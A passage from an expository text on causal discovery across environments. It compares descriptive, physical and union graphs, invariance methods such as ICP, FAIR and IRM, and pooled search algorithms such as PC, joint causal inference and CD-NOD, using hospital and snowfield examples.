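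Every arrow in a descriptive graph is also in the physical graph for that environment, and every arrow in a physical graph is in the union graph. Each arrow in the union graph appears in the physical graph of at least one environment, but it can be missing from all the descriptive graphs. Suppose an alarm is silent below freezing and sounds above it. The alarm is always silent in the winter data and always sounds in the summer data, so it doesn't vary with temperature within either season. An equation in which the alarm depends on the season instead of the temperature would produce the same data. Rabel and colleagues need an extra assumption to exclude such cases.

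### When the ranges overlap

A few warm winter days would show whether the snowfield's mechanism changes between summer and winter. If run-off at 10 °C is the same in both seasons, the mechanism hasn't changed, but if there is no run-off in winter at that temperature, it has.

With many variables the overlap is harder to find. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train a classifier to guess which of two environments a case came from. The cases it can't place with confidence are common to both, and only among those do they compare how the outcome depends on the features. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the features in the two environments, the comparison gives each value $x$ a weight proportional to

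$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

which is zero wherever either environment has no data. In the freezing example the classifier would tell winter from summer perfectly by temperature, and there would be nothing left to compare. *OoD-Bench* (2021) similarly has a separate measure, "diversity shift", for differences at values where one environment has almost no data.

A difference in an outcome's behaviour at the same feature values is good evidence of a changed mechanism only if no hidden common cause is involved. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distribution of an outcome given a feature can change because a common cause becomes more or less frequent, even though every other mechanism stays the same. Its example is a treatment that doctors prescribe mainly to severe cases.

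Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones, and that doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. In a hospital where half the cases are severe, 50% of treated patients recover and 70% of untreated ones. In a hospital where 6.5% are severe, about 79% recover in both groups. If nobody recorded severity, treatment and recovery would look unrelated in the second hospital, although the treatment works equally well in both. Both hospitals have treated and untreated patients, so overlap does not prevent this.

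Nanavati and colleagues therefore distinguish an intrinsic shift, which is a change in a true mechanism, from a shift observed in the records. An intrinsic shift generally produces an observed one, but an observed shift can occur without an intrinsic one, as in the second hospital. Rabel and colleagues' conclusions about mechanisms depend on their assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

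### When they don't

Without warm winter days, there is a rival to the freezing equation that no amount of data from the same seasons could exclude:

$$Y := \mathbb{1}(R)\,\max(T,0) + \eta_Y$$

Here winter does switch the mechanism off. The two equations differ only on winter days above freezing, when the first predicts run-off and the second predicts none, and the records contain no such days.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) treats the general problem, in which two models can agree on everything observed and still have different causal functions outside the observed range. Choosing between them requires assuming that any two candidate functions that agree within the range also agree beyond it. Straight lines have this property, since two points fix a line. If the assumption is wrong, however, it gives a definite but wrong answer. For example, a straight line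 fitted to the winter days alone is flat, and would predict no run-off at 20 °C.

### The position of the context variable

The rest of the graph sometimes provides evidence missing from the two variables alone. If the season changes the mechanism that produces $Y$, then $R$ appears in the equation for $Y$, so $R$ is a parent of $Y$. The season can therefore change only the mechanisms of $R$'s children. If a link disappears in winter and neither variable it connects could be a child of $R$, the link is still in the physical graph.

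Rabel and colleagues apply this to the freezing example after adding a variable $M$ between season and temperature, such as hours of sunshine. Independence tests on the summer data give the undirected chain $R - M - T - Y$. The winter tests give the same chain without the link between $T$ and $Y$. Neither $T$ nor $Y$ is next to $R$, so the missing link isn't evidence of a changed mechanism, and the explanation must lie further up the chain. In this example, winter differs from summer only in its temperatures. Without $M$, the chain would be $R - T - Y$, and the tests couldn't rule out that $Y$ affects $T$. In that case the mechanism for $T$ could have changed, because $T$ would be next to $R$.

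This argument favours the simpler model but doesn't prove it, because the rival equation produces the same data and so passes the same tests. The usual assumption in this field, called faithfulness, excludes the rival. Under faithfulness, an independence in the data reflects a missing arrow and not a coincidence. A winter switch that would matter only on warm days would be such a coincidence.

A missing edge can also show that the mechanism changed. Suppose $R$ is a parent of $Y$, and it neither influences $Y$'s other parents nor shares any causes with them. Those parents then have the same range in every environment, so a link can vanish only if the mechanism changed. Being a parent of $Y$ isn't enough if $R$ influences the other parents or shares causes with them. In the equation $Y := g(X) + \gamma R + \eta_Y$, for example, $R$ shifts the average of $Y$, but the link from $X$ may be missing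 only because $g$ is flat over the values of $X$ in one environment.

### Ranges that are narrow but not empty

With limited data, a link can look absent even if the equation isn't flat. Suppose $Y := X + \eta_Y$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If $X$ also has a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary correlation test on 100 records will almost certainly find the link. If $X$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the test will miss it about five times in six. A sample of 10,000 would reveal this link, but a larger sample of winter days below freezing would still show no link because the equation is flat there.

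Rabel and colleagues sketch a test for this situation. The first step is to estimate from the combined data how $Y$ depends on $X$. The second is to use that estimate to generate many artificial sets of $Y$ values from the $X$ values in the environment where the link seems to be missing. The third is to run the original independence test on each artificial dataset. If it usually finds no link in these datasets either, the narrow range of $X$ is enough to explain the original result. If it nearly always finds one, the mechanism has probably changed.

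The paper's example is a solar-powered weather station that turns its panels on command. Normally the panels' orientation affects how much power they produce. The station reports a fault twice, and both times orientation and power have become unrelated. The first fault happens in daylight, when a working mechanism would have produced a visible effect, so an engineer should inspect the mechanism that turns the panels. The second happens at night, when there is too little light for orientation to matter, so the physical graph keeps the arrow from orientation to power. The turning mechanism may be broken then too, but the data are no evidence of it, and something else must explain the fault report.

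The test is only a proposal so far, and Rabel and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the relationship well enough is very difficult in practice. The test is also informative only if summer and winter temperatures overlap. If summer never gets below 5 °C, the estimated curve at winter temperatures comes either from the winter data, which it will match anyway, or from extending the summer line below zero. The extended line would predict a strong link in winter, so the test would wrongly indicate that the mechanism had changed.

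### Which graph to use

The descriptive graph is the simplest account of one environment. Someone predicting winter run-off from winter data has no reason to include temperature, since an arrow with no effect would only complicate the model. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a similar idea for systems that change over time, dropping an arrow within a region of states if its effect is zero throughout that region. Rabel and colleagues also mention neural networks, in which nearly every unit can affect every unit in the next layer. For pictures of cats, many units are practically constant, so the descriptive graph is much sparser than the network's full wiring.

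The physical graph is the simplest account of one environment *given the others*. It is built by assuming that mechanisms are the same everywhere and removing an arrow only if there is evidence against that. This makes it the better starting point for asking what would happen on a warm winter day. However, it may include an arrow that has never been seen to operate in the environment in question, because the arrow operates elsewhere and nobody has shown that it is off here.

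The choice between the two graphs often makes no difference. Günther and colleagues give conditions under which they coincide, and use these to prove that their search algorithm finds real changes of mechanism. Roughly, only an explicit switch can make an equation stop depending on a cause, and every variable must vary in every environment. Linear models with switches normally qualify, including the running example, where severity has the same distribution in every hospital. A missing arrow there always means that $s_k = 0$. But even a linear model fails the second condition if a cause is constant in one environment, as sunlight is at night.

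### Spurious mechanisms that were out of range

None of this work is about spurious features, but the graphs apply to them directly. Suppose that staff order extra bedside scans only for patients whose severity $Y$ is above 3, so the running example's equation for the scan feature becomes

$$Z := \max(Y - 3,\, 0) + \varepsilon.$$

All the training data come from a clinic whose patients never exceed severity 2. $Z$ is pure noise there, so an analyst might record the mechanism as inactive. Then an epidemic brings in patients of severity 5 and 6, and $Z$ begins to track severity. The staff still follow the same rule, so the mechanism has not changed, but a spurious association has appeared at deployment.

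The analyst could not have seen the risk in the physical graph, because with only one environment all three graphs are the same. If the training data had also included a referral hospital with very sick patients and the same rule, the union graph would contain $Y \to Z$. The clinic's descriptive graph would still lack the arrow, but its physical graph would keep it, indicating that the link could appear there too. If a third hospital had equally sick patients but scanned all of them at the bedside, the feature would be unrelated to severity, even when severity is above 3. That would be evidence that the mechanism is off there, and an epidemic wouldn't turn it on. Each switch in a table therefore needs three possible values: on, off and *untested*. The clinic's switch is untested, so recording it as 0 would wrongly treat it like the third hospital's.

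What matters is the range of the mechanism's inputs, in this case the severity of the illness. This range is hard to check at deployment because severity is the quantity the predictor is meant to estimate, so the analyst may have to infer from other signs that patients have become sicker. If the spurious association comes from a hidden common cause, nobody can check the range at all. Selection can also create an association between the feature and the outcome in the records without an arrow between them in either graph.

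Causal features can also leave their training range. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) argues informally that this is mainly a problem for non-causal features, because a new environment can't produce the same outcomes without the same causes. That is plausible when the outcomes are a fixed set of categories, but less so in the epidemic, where exposure to the infection, $C$, may also rise beyond anything in the clinic's records. The rule that links exposure to severity is then as untested at those values as the rule for ordering scans.

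## What comparing environments can identify

An analyst with records from several hospitals may have no causal graph, only a table with columns for the features, the outcome and the hospital. Methods based on invariance use this table to try to find features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, since the effect of a cause should persist while spurious mechanisms switch on and off. How well this works depends on which spurious mechanisms are on in some training hospitals and off in others, and on whether the method selects recorded features or builds new ones from them.

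### Invariant causal prediction

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP). A set of features $S$ is invariant if the outcome has the same distribution given those features in every environment:

$$P_e(Y \mid X_S) = P_{e'}(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'.$$

ICP tests every candidate set and reports only the features that all the accepted sets share. It assumes that no environment changes the rule that produces $Y$. The full set of direct causes is then invariant, so it is one of the accepted sets, and any feature that belongs to all of them must be a direct cause. With limited data, the test may reject the true set by mistake. The analyst chooses the allowed rate of this error, typically 5%.

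Take the running example with a single spurious feature $Z$, active in hospital A and inactive in hospital B:

| Features used | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $0$ | Yes |
| $C$ | $C$ | $C$ | Yes |
| $Z$ | $2Z/3$ | $0$ | No |
| $C$ and $Z$ | $(C+Z)/2$ | $C$ | No |

ICP correctly rejects both sets that contain $Z$. But it accepts both $\{C\}$ and the empty set, and since it reports only variables that appear in every accepted set, it reports no causes. The empty set passes because exposure $C$ has the same distribution in both hospitals, and severity therefore does too. If average exposure in hospital B were 1 instead of 0, average severity there would also be 1, and ICP would reject the empty set and report $C$. For ICP to identify a cause this way, the distribution of that cause has to differ between hospitals.

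### What the environments must vary

The theorem in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* describes exactly which sets pass. Write $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ for the direct causes of the outcome and $\mathrm{DE}(Y)$ for its descendants, meaning everything it affects directly or indirectly. Under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are

$$\{S : \mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq S \ \text{ and } \ S \cap \mathrm{DE}(Y) = \emptyset\}.$$

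A set is invariant if it contains all the direct causes and no descendants. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one. For example, adding a patient's shoe size to $\{C\}$ leaves the set invariant. The theorem also assumes no hidden common causes, and that the features cover the same range in every environment.

The first condition, descendant activation, is that conditioning on any set containing a descendant of $Y$ gives different distributions of $Y$ in at least two environments. This holds if, for each descendant, some environment changes a mechanism on a path from $Y$ to that descendant. In the running example, this means each switch is on in one training hospital and off in another.

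Parent activation applies the same requirement to any set that omits a direct cause. It normally holds if each cause's distribution, given the other causes, shifts in some environment, provided the shifts don't cancel or disappear before reaching $Y$. They can disappear when an effect saturates. Suppose two infections both raise severity, up to some maximum. In a hospital where the first infection has already brought every patient to that maximum, a change in the second does not affect severity.

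The two conditions matter for different methods. If parent activation fails, sets that omit causes pass the invariance test, and the accepted sets may have no feature in common, as in the table. If only descendant activation fails, every accepted set still contains all the direct causes, so ICP still reports the right answer. But if a third feature $Z_3$ is active in every training hospital, $\{C, Z_3\}$ is also invariant, and its error is 1/2, compared with 1 for $C$ alone. A method that prefers the most accurate invariant set will pick $\{C, Z_3\}$, and its predictions will be wrong at any hospital where $Z_3$ is inactive.

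The paper tests the theorem on eight random simulated models that satisfy both conditions by construction. Each model has eight features, three of which are direct causes. At a sample size of 1,000, the test always accepted the set of direct causes and every set that added one other non-descendant to it. It rejected every smaller subset of the direct causes and every descendant on its own. Recovering the smallest set is harder because it requires many correct decisions at once. Recovery succeeded in three of the eight models at a sample size of 500, six at 1,000 and seven at 2,000.

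Another experiment, with 1,000 features and four direct causes, varied how much the causes shifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the true causes and the features common to all accepted sets was 0.41 when every environment shifted every cause, 0.15 when each cause shifted in only one environment, and 0.03 when no cause shifted. The last case matches the running example, and the method again mostly reported nothing rather than the wrong features.

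### Testing for invariance

All this assumes a reliable test of whether a set is invariant, and such tests are surprisingly hard to build. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* compares several designs on the true set of causes, where every rejection is an error. The intended error rate was 0.05, but with linear mechanisms, one natural design had a rate of 0.493 and another 1.000.

The first of these fits one regression to all the data, groups the records by predicted outcome, and compares the errors of different environments within each group. But records with the same predicted outcome can have quite different features, so the environments still differ within a group. The second, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both the outcome and the environment from the features and checks whether the residuals are correlated. It breaks down when the environment can be predicted almost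 perfectly from the features. Strong differences between hospitals make invariance informative but leave little overlap in which to test it.

The test the paper adopts groups records by the features themselves. Its false-positive rates were 0.067, 0.060 and 0.087 under three kinds of mechanism. It rejected sets containing all the causes and one descendant only 28% of the time, compared with 86% for a version without the grouping. This matters little in a search that starts with the smallest sets and stops at the first set the test accepts. But someone looking for the largest or most accurate invariant set would accept a spurious feature about seven times in ten.

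### The largest invariant set

The FAIR estimator looks for that larger set. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, combine the ordinary prediction error with a penalty. For squared error, a predictor $g$ that uses the features $S_g$ has the cost

$$\sum_e E_e\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big] + \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_e E_e\Big[\big(g(X) - E_e[Y \mid X_{S_g}]\big)^2\Big].$$

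The second sum is zero if $g$ is the best prediction from its own features in every environment. In practice, a second model in each environment is trained to predict the errors of $g$ from the same features, and any success raises the penalty.

FAIR needs less variation between environments than ICP. To identify the true invariant set $S^*$, FAIR needs the best prediction of $Y$ from a set of features to differ between at least two environments only if adding that set to $S^*$ would distort the pooled prediction. ICP needs such a difference for every set whose pooled prediction is wrong, including sets that merely omit a cause. In the table above, the empty set passes the invariance test but adds no distortion, so FAIR's condition holds. FAIR then selects $C$, with an error of 1, over the empty set, with an error of 2.

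Gu and colleagues also work out which effects of $Y$ must have a changing mechanism for the method to recover exactly the direct causes. These are the direct effects that are not downstream of another direct effect. In the running example, no spurious feature influences another, so every one of them needs a switch that differs between training hospitals. Two hospitals are enough for any number of features if one has all the switches on and the other has them all off.

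If the switch for a spurious mechanism never changes in training, the method keeps the corresponding feature. Gu and colleagues call the resulting set the "pragmatic direct causes", because the training data contain no evidence against them. A predictor built on them remains valid in a new environment as long as the only mechanisms that change are ones that already changed in training. This condition fails if, for example, a new hospital drops a routine that all the training hospitals followed.

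FAIR compares average outcomes, whereas ICP compares whole distributions, and averages can agree by coincidence. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, use a model where $Y$ has variance 1 and produces a feature $X_2 = sY + \varepsilon$, with $s = 1/2$ in one environment and $s = 2$ in the other. The best weight for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is $s/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.4 in both. So $X_2$ on its own passes FAIR's comparison, even though $Y$'s effect on it is four times as large in the second environment. Comparing the variance of the prediction errors would reveal the difference, because it is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. A single on-off switch can't produce this coincidence, because the best weight is zero where the mechanism is off and nonzero where it is on.

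#### The cost of the search

Two environments may be enough to identify the invariant set, but finding it can still take too long. Testing every subset of 30 features takes more than a billion tests. The 2025 paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero best linear predictor in two environments, given the exact covariances. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

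The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a pair of environments so that each solution of the puzzle corresponds to one invariant set. The problem stays hard even when the identification condition guarantees a well-defined answer and the environments differ greatly. In ordinary variable selection, by contrast, fast approximations usually predict well even if they pick some wrong variables. FAIR avoids listing the subsets by training with a form of gradient descent, which works well in practice but is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

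Gu and colleagues propose a compromise between pooled training and the causal predictor. Their estimator minimises the pooled error plus a penalty on each feature's weight, and the penalty is larger for features that make the best predictions vary more between environments. Raising the overall penalty gradually moves the solution from the pooled predictor to the causal one. This takes little computation if the relations among the variables are simple enough.

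The hardness result concerns the worst case, and the running example is much easier. Each $Z_k$ with a changing switch fails the invariance test when tested alone, so ten tests are enough for ten features. Testing features one at a time is not safe in general, because a true cause can also fail when tested alone if the other causes shift between hospitals.

### Invariant risk minimisation

In an image, the columns are pixels, and no single pixel is a cause of anything interesting. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues designed partly for data in which the causal variables are mixed together, therefore learns its own features. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a predictor $w$ turns these into a prediction. The same $w$ must be the best possible one in every environment. With $m$ environments, and $R^e$ for the average error in environment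 $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

Each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the whole very hard to solve. The practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_e \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

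The gradient $\nabla_w R^e$ measures how quickly the error in one hospital would change if $w$ were adjusted for that hospital alone. If it is zero in every hospital, no hospital would gain from a small adjustment of its own. The number $\lambda$ sets how much keeping these gradients small matters relative to accuracy.

### Two switches that look invariant together

The freedom to build new features has a price, which the running example with two spurious features makes plain. Let $Z_1$ be active only in hospital 1 and $Z_2$ only in hospital 2. In hospital 1, $Z_1 = Y + \varepsilon_1$ and $Z_2 = \varepsilon_2$. In hospital 2 the roles are reversed. In both hospitals the sum is therefore

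$$Z_1 + Z_2 = Y + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2,$$

which is the outcome plus noise of variance 2. A method that can see only $C$ and this sum finds no difference between the hospitals at all. The best predictor from the two is $(2C + Z_1 + Z_2)/3$ in both, with an error of 2/3, and $C$ alone has an error of 1. The table compares them in all four possible hospitals:

| Active | Best predictor from $C$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | Its error | Error of $(2C+Z_1+Z_2)/3$ | Error of $C$ |
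|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ only | $(C+Z_1)/2$ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| $Z_2$ only | $(C+Z_2)/2$ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Neither | $C$ | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Both | $(C+Z_1+Z_2)/3$ | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1 |

Where neither mechanism is active, the predictor becomes $(2C + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)/3$. It gives too little weight to exposure and adds noise, so its error is $C/3 + \varepsilon_Y - (\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)/3$, with variance $1/9 + 1 + 2/9 = 4/3$.

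Selection among the original features rejects this predictor. FAIR's tester can use $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ separately, and in hospital 1 it improves on the predictor with $(C + Z_1)/2$. Under the objective given earlier, the false predictor scores worse than $C$ once $\gamma$ exceeds 4, and Gu and colleagues suggest a value such as 36 for finding causes. IRM can instead use the representation $\Phi = (C,\ Z_1 + Z_2)$, for which the same $w$ is best in both hospitals. This representation satisfies the constraint exactly and has lower error than $C$, so IRM selects it over $C$. Comparing whole distributions would not rule it out, because $C$, $Y$ and $Z_1 + Z_2$ have the same joint distribution in both hospitals.

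Selection is safe here only because the records store the two features in separate columns. If a billing system stored only the total number of extras per patient, that sum would be a single column, and ICP and FAIR would accept it too.

A third hospital with neither mechanism active exposes the false predictor, since the best weights there are 1 for $C$ and 0 for the sum. A hospital with both active also exposes it, because the best weights change there too, even though the false predictor's error falls to 4/9.

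But one has to check the weights separately. IRMv1, the usual implementation of IRM, checks only a single multiplier on the whole prediction. In the hospital with neither mechanism active, any multiplier other than 1 makes the prediction worse, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero there. Averaged over the first three hospitals in the table, the false predictor's error is 8/9, still lower than that of $C$, so IRMv1 would select it even with the third hospital in the training data. The penalty is exactly zero only because of the example's variances, but it illustrates why checking a single number is a weak test. Arjovsky and colleagues found that representations of higher rank, which pass on more independent numbers, need fewer environments.

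#### Fake invariance

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls a function $\Phi(Z_s)$ of the spurious features "fake invariant" if the outcome doesn't depend on the environment given both the causal features and $\Phi(Z_s)$, but does depend on it given $\Phi(Z_s)$ alone. The sum $Z_1 + Z_2$ meets the first condition in the two training hospitals. It also meets the second if exposure is more common in one of them, because the same sum then predicts a different severity in each hospital.

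Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to having too few environments for the number of spurious features, and they add a separate variable for fake invariant features to the causal graph. The part of the graph around this variable is supposed to switch off when there are enough environments. They credit this idea to Watson and colleagues' heterogeneous causal graph, but the resemblance is loose. In Watson and colleagues' model, a characteristic of the person switches an effect on or off. Here the switch depends on how many hospitals the analyst included. That number can't alter how any patient's record came about, and the sum is computed by the learner rather than produced by any hospital.

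The proposed remedy trains a selector to keep the features that make all the others redundant. It assumes that a fake invariant feature adds nothing once the causal features are known. But in the running example, adding the sum lowers the error from 1 to 2/3, so the redundancy criterion would not exclude it.

### How many environments are enough

The two-switch example is the smallest case of a general result. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a classification model with a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same frequencies in every environment. Invariant features have mean $y\mu_c$ in every environment, while $d_e$ environmental features have mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ differs between environments. All features have normally distributed noise. The learner sees a fixed linear mixture of the features that preserves all their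 information, and has unlimited data from each environment.

With more than $d_e$ environments, and under mild conditions, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has a nonzero classifier does not use the environmental features. If there are $d_e$ environments or fewer and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower error than the best predictor without them. Solving IRM's optimization problem exactly then gives the wrong predictor.

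*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) gives the mild conditions. The means must be affinely independent, meaning that no mean is a combination of the others with weights adding to 1, and the noise variances must meet a similar requirement.

A simple example with switches shows the threshold. Each of $K$ spurious features is active in only one hospital, and each hospital has a different active feature. The sum of the features is then $Y$ plus noise of variance $K$ in all $K$ hospitals. Using this sum along with $C$ to predict $Y$ lowers the error from 1 to $K/(K+1)$ in these hospitals, but raises it to $(K+2)/(K+1)$ in a hospital where no feature is active. With ten features, the error falls to 0.91 in the first case and rises to 1.09 in the second.

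The problem is much worse with fewer hospitals. If there are only two, with five of the ten features active in the first and the other five in the second, the sum is $5Y$ plus noise of variance 10 in both. A predictor that combines the sum with $C$ has an error of 0.29 in training and 1.71 where no feature is active. The sum alone has a training error of 1/3, well below the error of 1 for the real cause. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in their model, a predictor that uses *only* environmental features can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant one when there are too few environments. This is more likely when there are far fewer environments than features.

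Which environments one has can matter more than how many. In a hospital where every spurious mechanism is off, no combination of the $Z_k$ carries information about $Y$, so the best weight on any such combination is zero. An invariant predictor must then give it zero weight everywhere, provided that the representation keeps $C$ as a separate feature. One such hospital and one other are therefore enough for any number of spurious features. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a list of zeros can't be part of a linearly independent set. An analyst who knew which hospital this was could skip the comparison and train there.

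#### Using more of the data

Wang and colleagues need fewer environments because they use information that IRM does not. Within one class, the average input differs between environments only because of the spurious features. The differences between these averages therefore point in spurious directions, and $d_e + 1$ environments are enough to find all of them. With $k$ classes, each environment has one average per class, which reduces the number to about $d_e/k + 1$.

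Their second method needs only two environments. Within a class, the covariance of the inputs is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part, and the spurious part is proportional to the environment's noise variance $\sigma_e^2$. Subtracting one environment's covariance from the other's cancels the invariant part and leaves the spurious directions, as long as the two noise variances differ. In the running example the variances are equal, because flipping a switch changes how $Z_k$ depends on severity but not its noise. The method would work if one hospital also recorded the spurious features less precisely.

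#### Nonlinear representations

Requiring a minimum number of environments stops helping when the representation can be any function. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's cases. Inside these balls, the predictor they construct uses only the invariant features, but everywhere else it uses all the features, as a predictor trained on pooled data would.

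On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. With 1,000 environmental features and balls of moderate size, fewer than one training case in a trillion falls outside the balls, so the IRM penalty is practically zero. In a new environment, nearly every case falls outside the balls if the environment's average is somewhat farther from the training averages than a typical case is from the average of its own environment. The predictor then behaves like one trained on the pooled data, and it can be wrong on about 97% of cases if the spurious associations are also strongly reversed.

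The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the penalised objective, but not that training will find it. Its existence means that a low penalty is no evidence of invariance outside the range of the training data. The snowfield posed the same problem, since records from winter days below freezing cannot show what happens on a warm winter day.

### Telling mechanisms apart

Ruling out false combinations is a different task from finding out how many separate mechanisms there are. For the second task, write down for each mechanism the hospitals in which it is on. With $m$ hospitals, this on-off record is a list of $m$ ones and zeros, and there are $2^m$ possible lists. Two of them are constant, always on and always off, and comparing hospitals reveals nothing about a mechanism that never changes. That leaves at most

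$$2^m - 2$$

distinct records. Two hospitals allow 2, three allow 6 and four allow 14.

Comparing hospitals can't distinguish between mechanisms that are on and off in the same hospitals. If bedside scanning and a special ward code always occur together, one routine that produces both fits the data as well as two separate routines. The difference matters if a new hospital adopts one without the other.

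At least four hospitals are needed for ten mechanisms to all have different records, whereas the linear theorem requires eleven for ten environmental features. Real hospitals may well repeat each other's practices, so more than four may be needed. False invariance is also possible even when the records differ. In the two-switch example, the records are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the only two that two hospitals allow, and the sum still passes as invariant.

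Adding a hospital where all the spurious mechanisms are off solves that problem in the running example, but it leaves fewer usable records because every record now has a zero in the same place. With $m$ hospitals in total, the number of usable records falls to $2^{m-1} - 1$, so ten mechanisms need five hospitals.

These counts assume that the analyst can fill in every entry. If a clinic's patients never get ill enough to trigger a routine, its entry is "untested", and a record such as (1, untested, 0) could be $(1,1,0)$ or $(1,0,0)$. If another mechanism has one of those two records, the analyst can't tell from the clinic's data whether the two mechanisms differ.

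## Estimating the graphs when environments are labelled

To find out which mechanisms are on in which hospital, an analyst has to estimate the graphs from records. This is easiest when each record is labelled with, for example, the hospital's name or whether a routine was running that day. The analyst must still decide whether to search for arrows in each hospital's records separately, in all the records together, or in whichever set suits each test.

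Most of the methods extend the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It then tests each pair for independence, first unconditionally, then given one neighbouring variable, then two, and so on. As soon as a test finds a pair independent, the algorithm permanently removes the edge between them. The remaining edges form the skeleton, a graph without arrowheads.

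The tests then determine the direction of some edges. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each joined to $M$ but not to each other. If they were independent in a test that didn't condition on $M$, then $M$ must be an effect of both, called a collider. For many other edges, either direction fits the same independences. The graphs that fit equally well form a Markov equivalence class, and PC can't distinguish between them.

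### Searching each environment separately

Running PC separately on each hospital's records and comparing the graphs wastes data. Suppose ten hospitals have 500 records each, and two variables have a correlation of 0.05. A standard test on one hospital's records detects the link about one time in five, while the same test on all 5,000 records detects it 94% of the time. Separate searches also give errors more chances to occur. If a link is absent from every hospital but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly detecting it, the link will appear in at least one of the ten graphs 40% of the time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) raise both problems in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*.

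Selection is a different problem because more data won't fix it. For example, a search restricted to one hospital's bedside-scanning days would falsely link flu admissions to staff absences, the two unrelated causes of the switch. The hospital label can have the same effect. If ambulances take patients to a referral hospital when they are very ill or live nearby, then patients there who live far away tend to be the very ill ones. Searching that hospital's data separately would therefore create a spurious link between home address and severity.

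### Pooling the data with the environment as a variable

In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) treat the environment as part of the system. They stack the data in one table, add columns that describe the environment, and run an ordinary search on the table. The only assumption they always make is that a single structural causal model covers both the system and its environments.

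The analyst can add background knowledge, most often that nothing in the system influences the environment. This is reasonable if the environment is a patient's age group, but not if it is a treatment that a doctor chose after examining the patient. The analyst can also make the stronger assumption that the environment and the system have no hidden common causes.

This second assumption can fail even in a randomised experiment. Mooij and colleagues describe an experiment where a coin flip decides which plants get sugar dissolved in water and which get nothing. If the table has a column for sugar but none for water, the analyst will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. Hospitals that adopt several routines together pose the same risk, since a column for bedside scanning may stand in for a ward code that nobody listed. Separate columns also help identify the graph. Mooij and colleagues give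 an example where three context columns determine the whole graph but a single combined column doesn't.

Pooling loses detail about individual environments. In the pooled table, $X$ and $Y$ are independent given the environment only if they are independent in *every* environment. A link that operates in one hospital out of ten therefore stays in the graph for all ten. The resulting union graph may contain cycles that no single environment has. For example, a car's engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill, but the wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill.

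#### CD-NOD

Huang and colleagues' method, CD-NOD, also pools the data and adds a column for the environment. Its steps are:

1. Join every pair of variables, including the environment $E$.
2. Test each variable for independence from $E$ given subsets of the other variables. If no subset makes it independent, record that its mechanism changes between environments.
3. Test every other pair for independence given subsets that may include $E$.
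4. Use the edges from $E$ to work out the directions of other edges.

The running example shows why $E$ belongs in the table. Let $Z_1$ be active only in hospital 1 and $Z_2$ only in hospital 2, with equal numbers of patients. Among patients of severity 3, $Z_1$ averages 3 in hospital 1 and 0 in hospital 2, while $Z_2$ averages 0 in hospital 1 and 3 in hospital 2. In the merged data, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ have a covariance of −2.25 among these patients, although neither affects the other. Without $E$, PC would draw a false edge between them. Including $E$ lets PC condition on the hospital as well as severity, and given both, the features are independent.

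Step 4 also correctly identifies $Z_1$ as an effect of the illness. The environment $E$ has an edge to $Z_1$ but not to severity $Y$, and $Y$ is independent of $E$ without conditioning on $Z_1$. So $Z_1$ is a collider, and the arrow must run from $Y$ to $Z_1$.

$Z_1$ has mean zero in both hospitals, but its variance changes from 3 to 1. A test based on correlation with $E$ would miss this change, so Huang and colleagues use a test that can detect any form of dependence.

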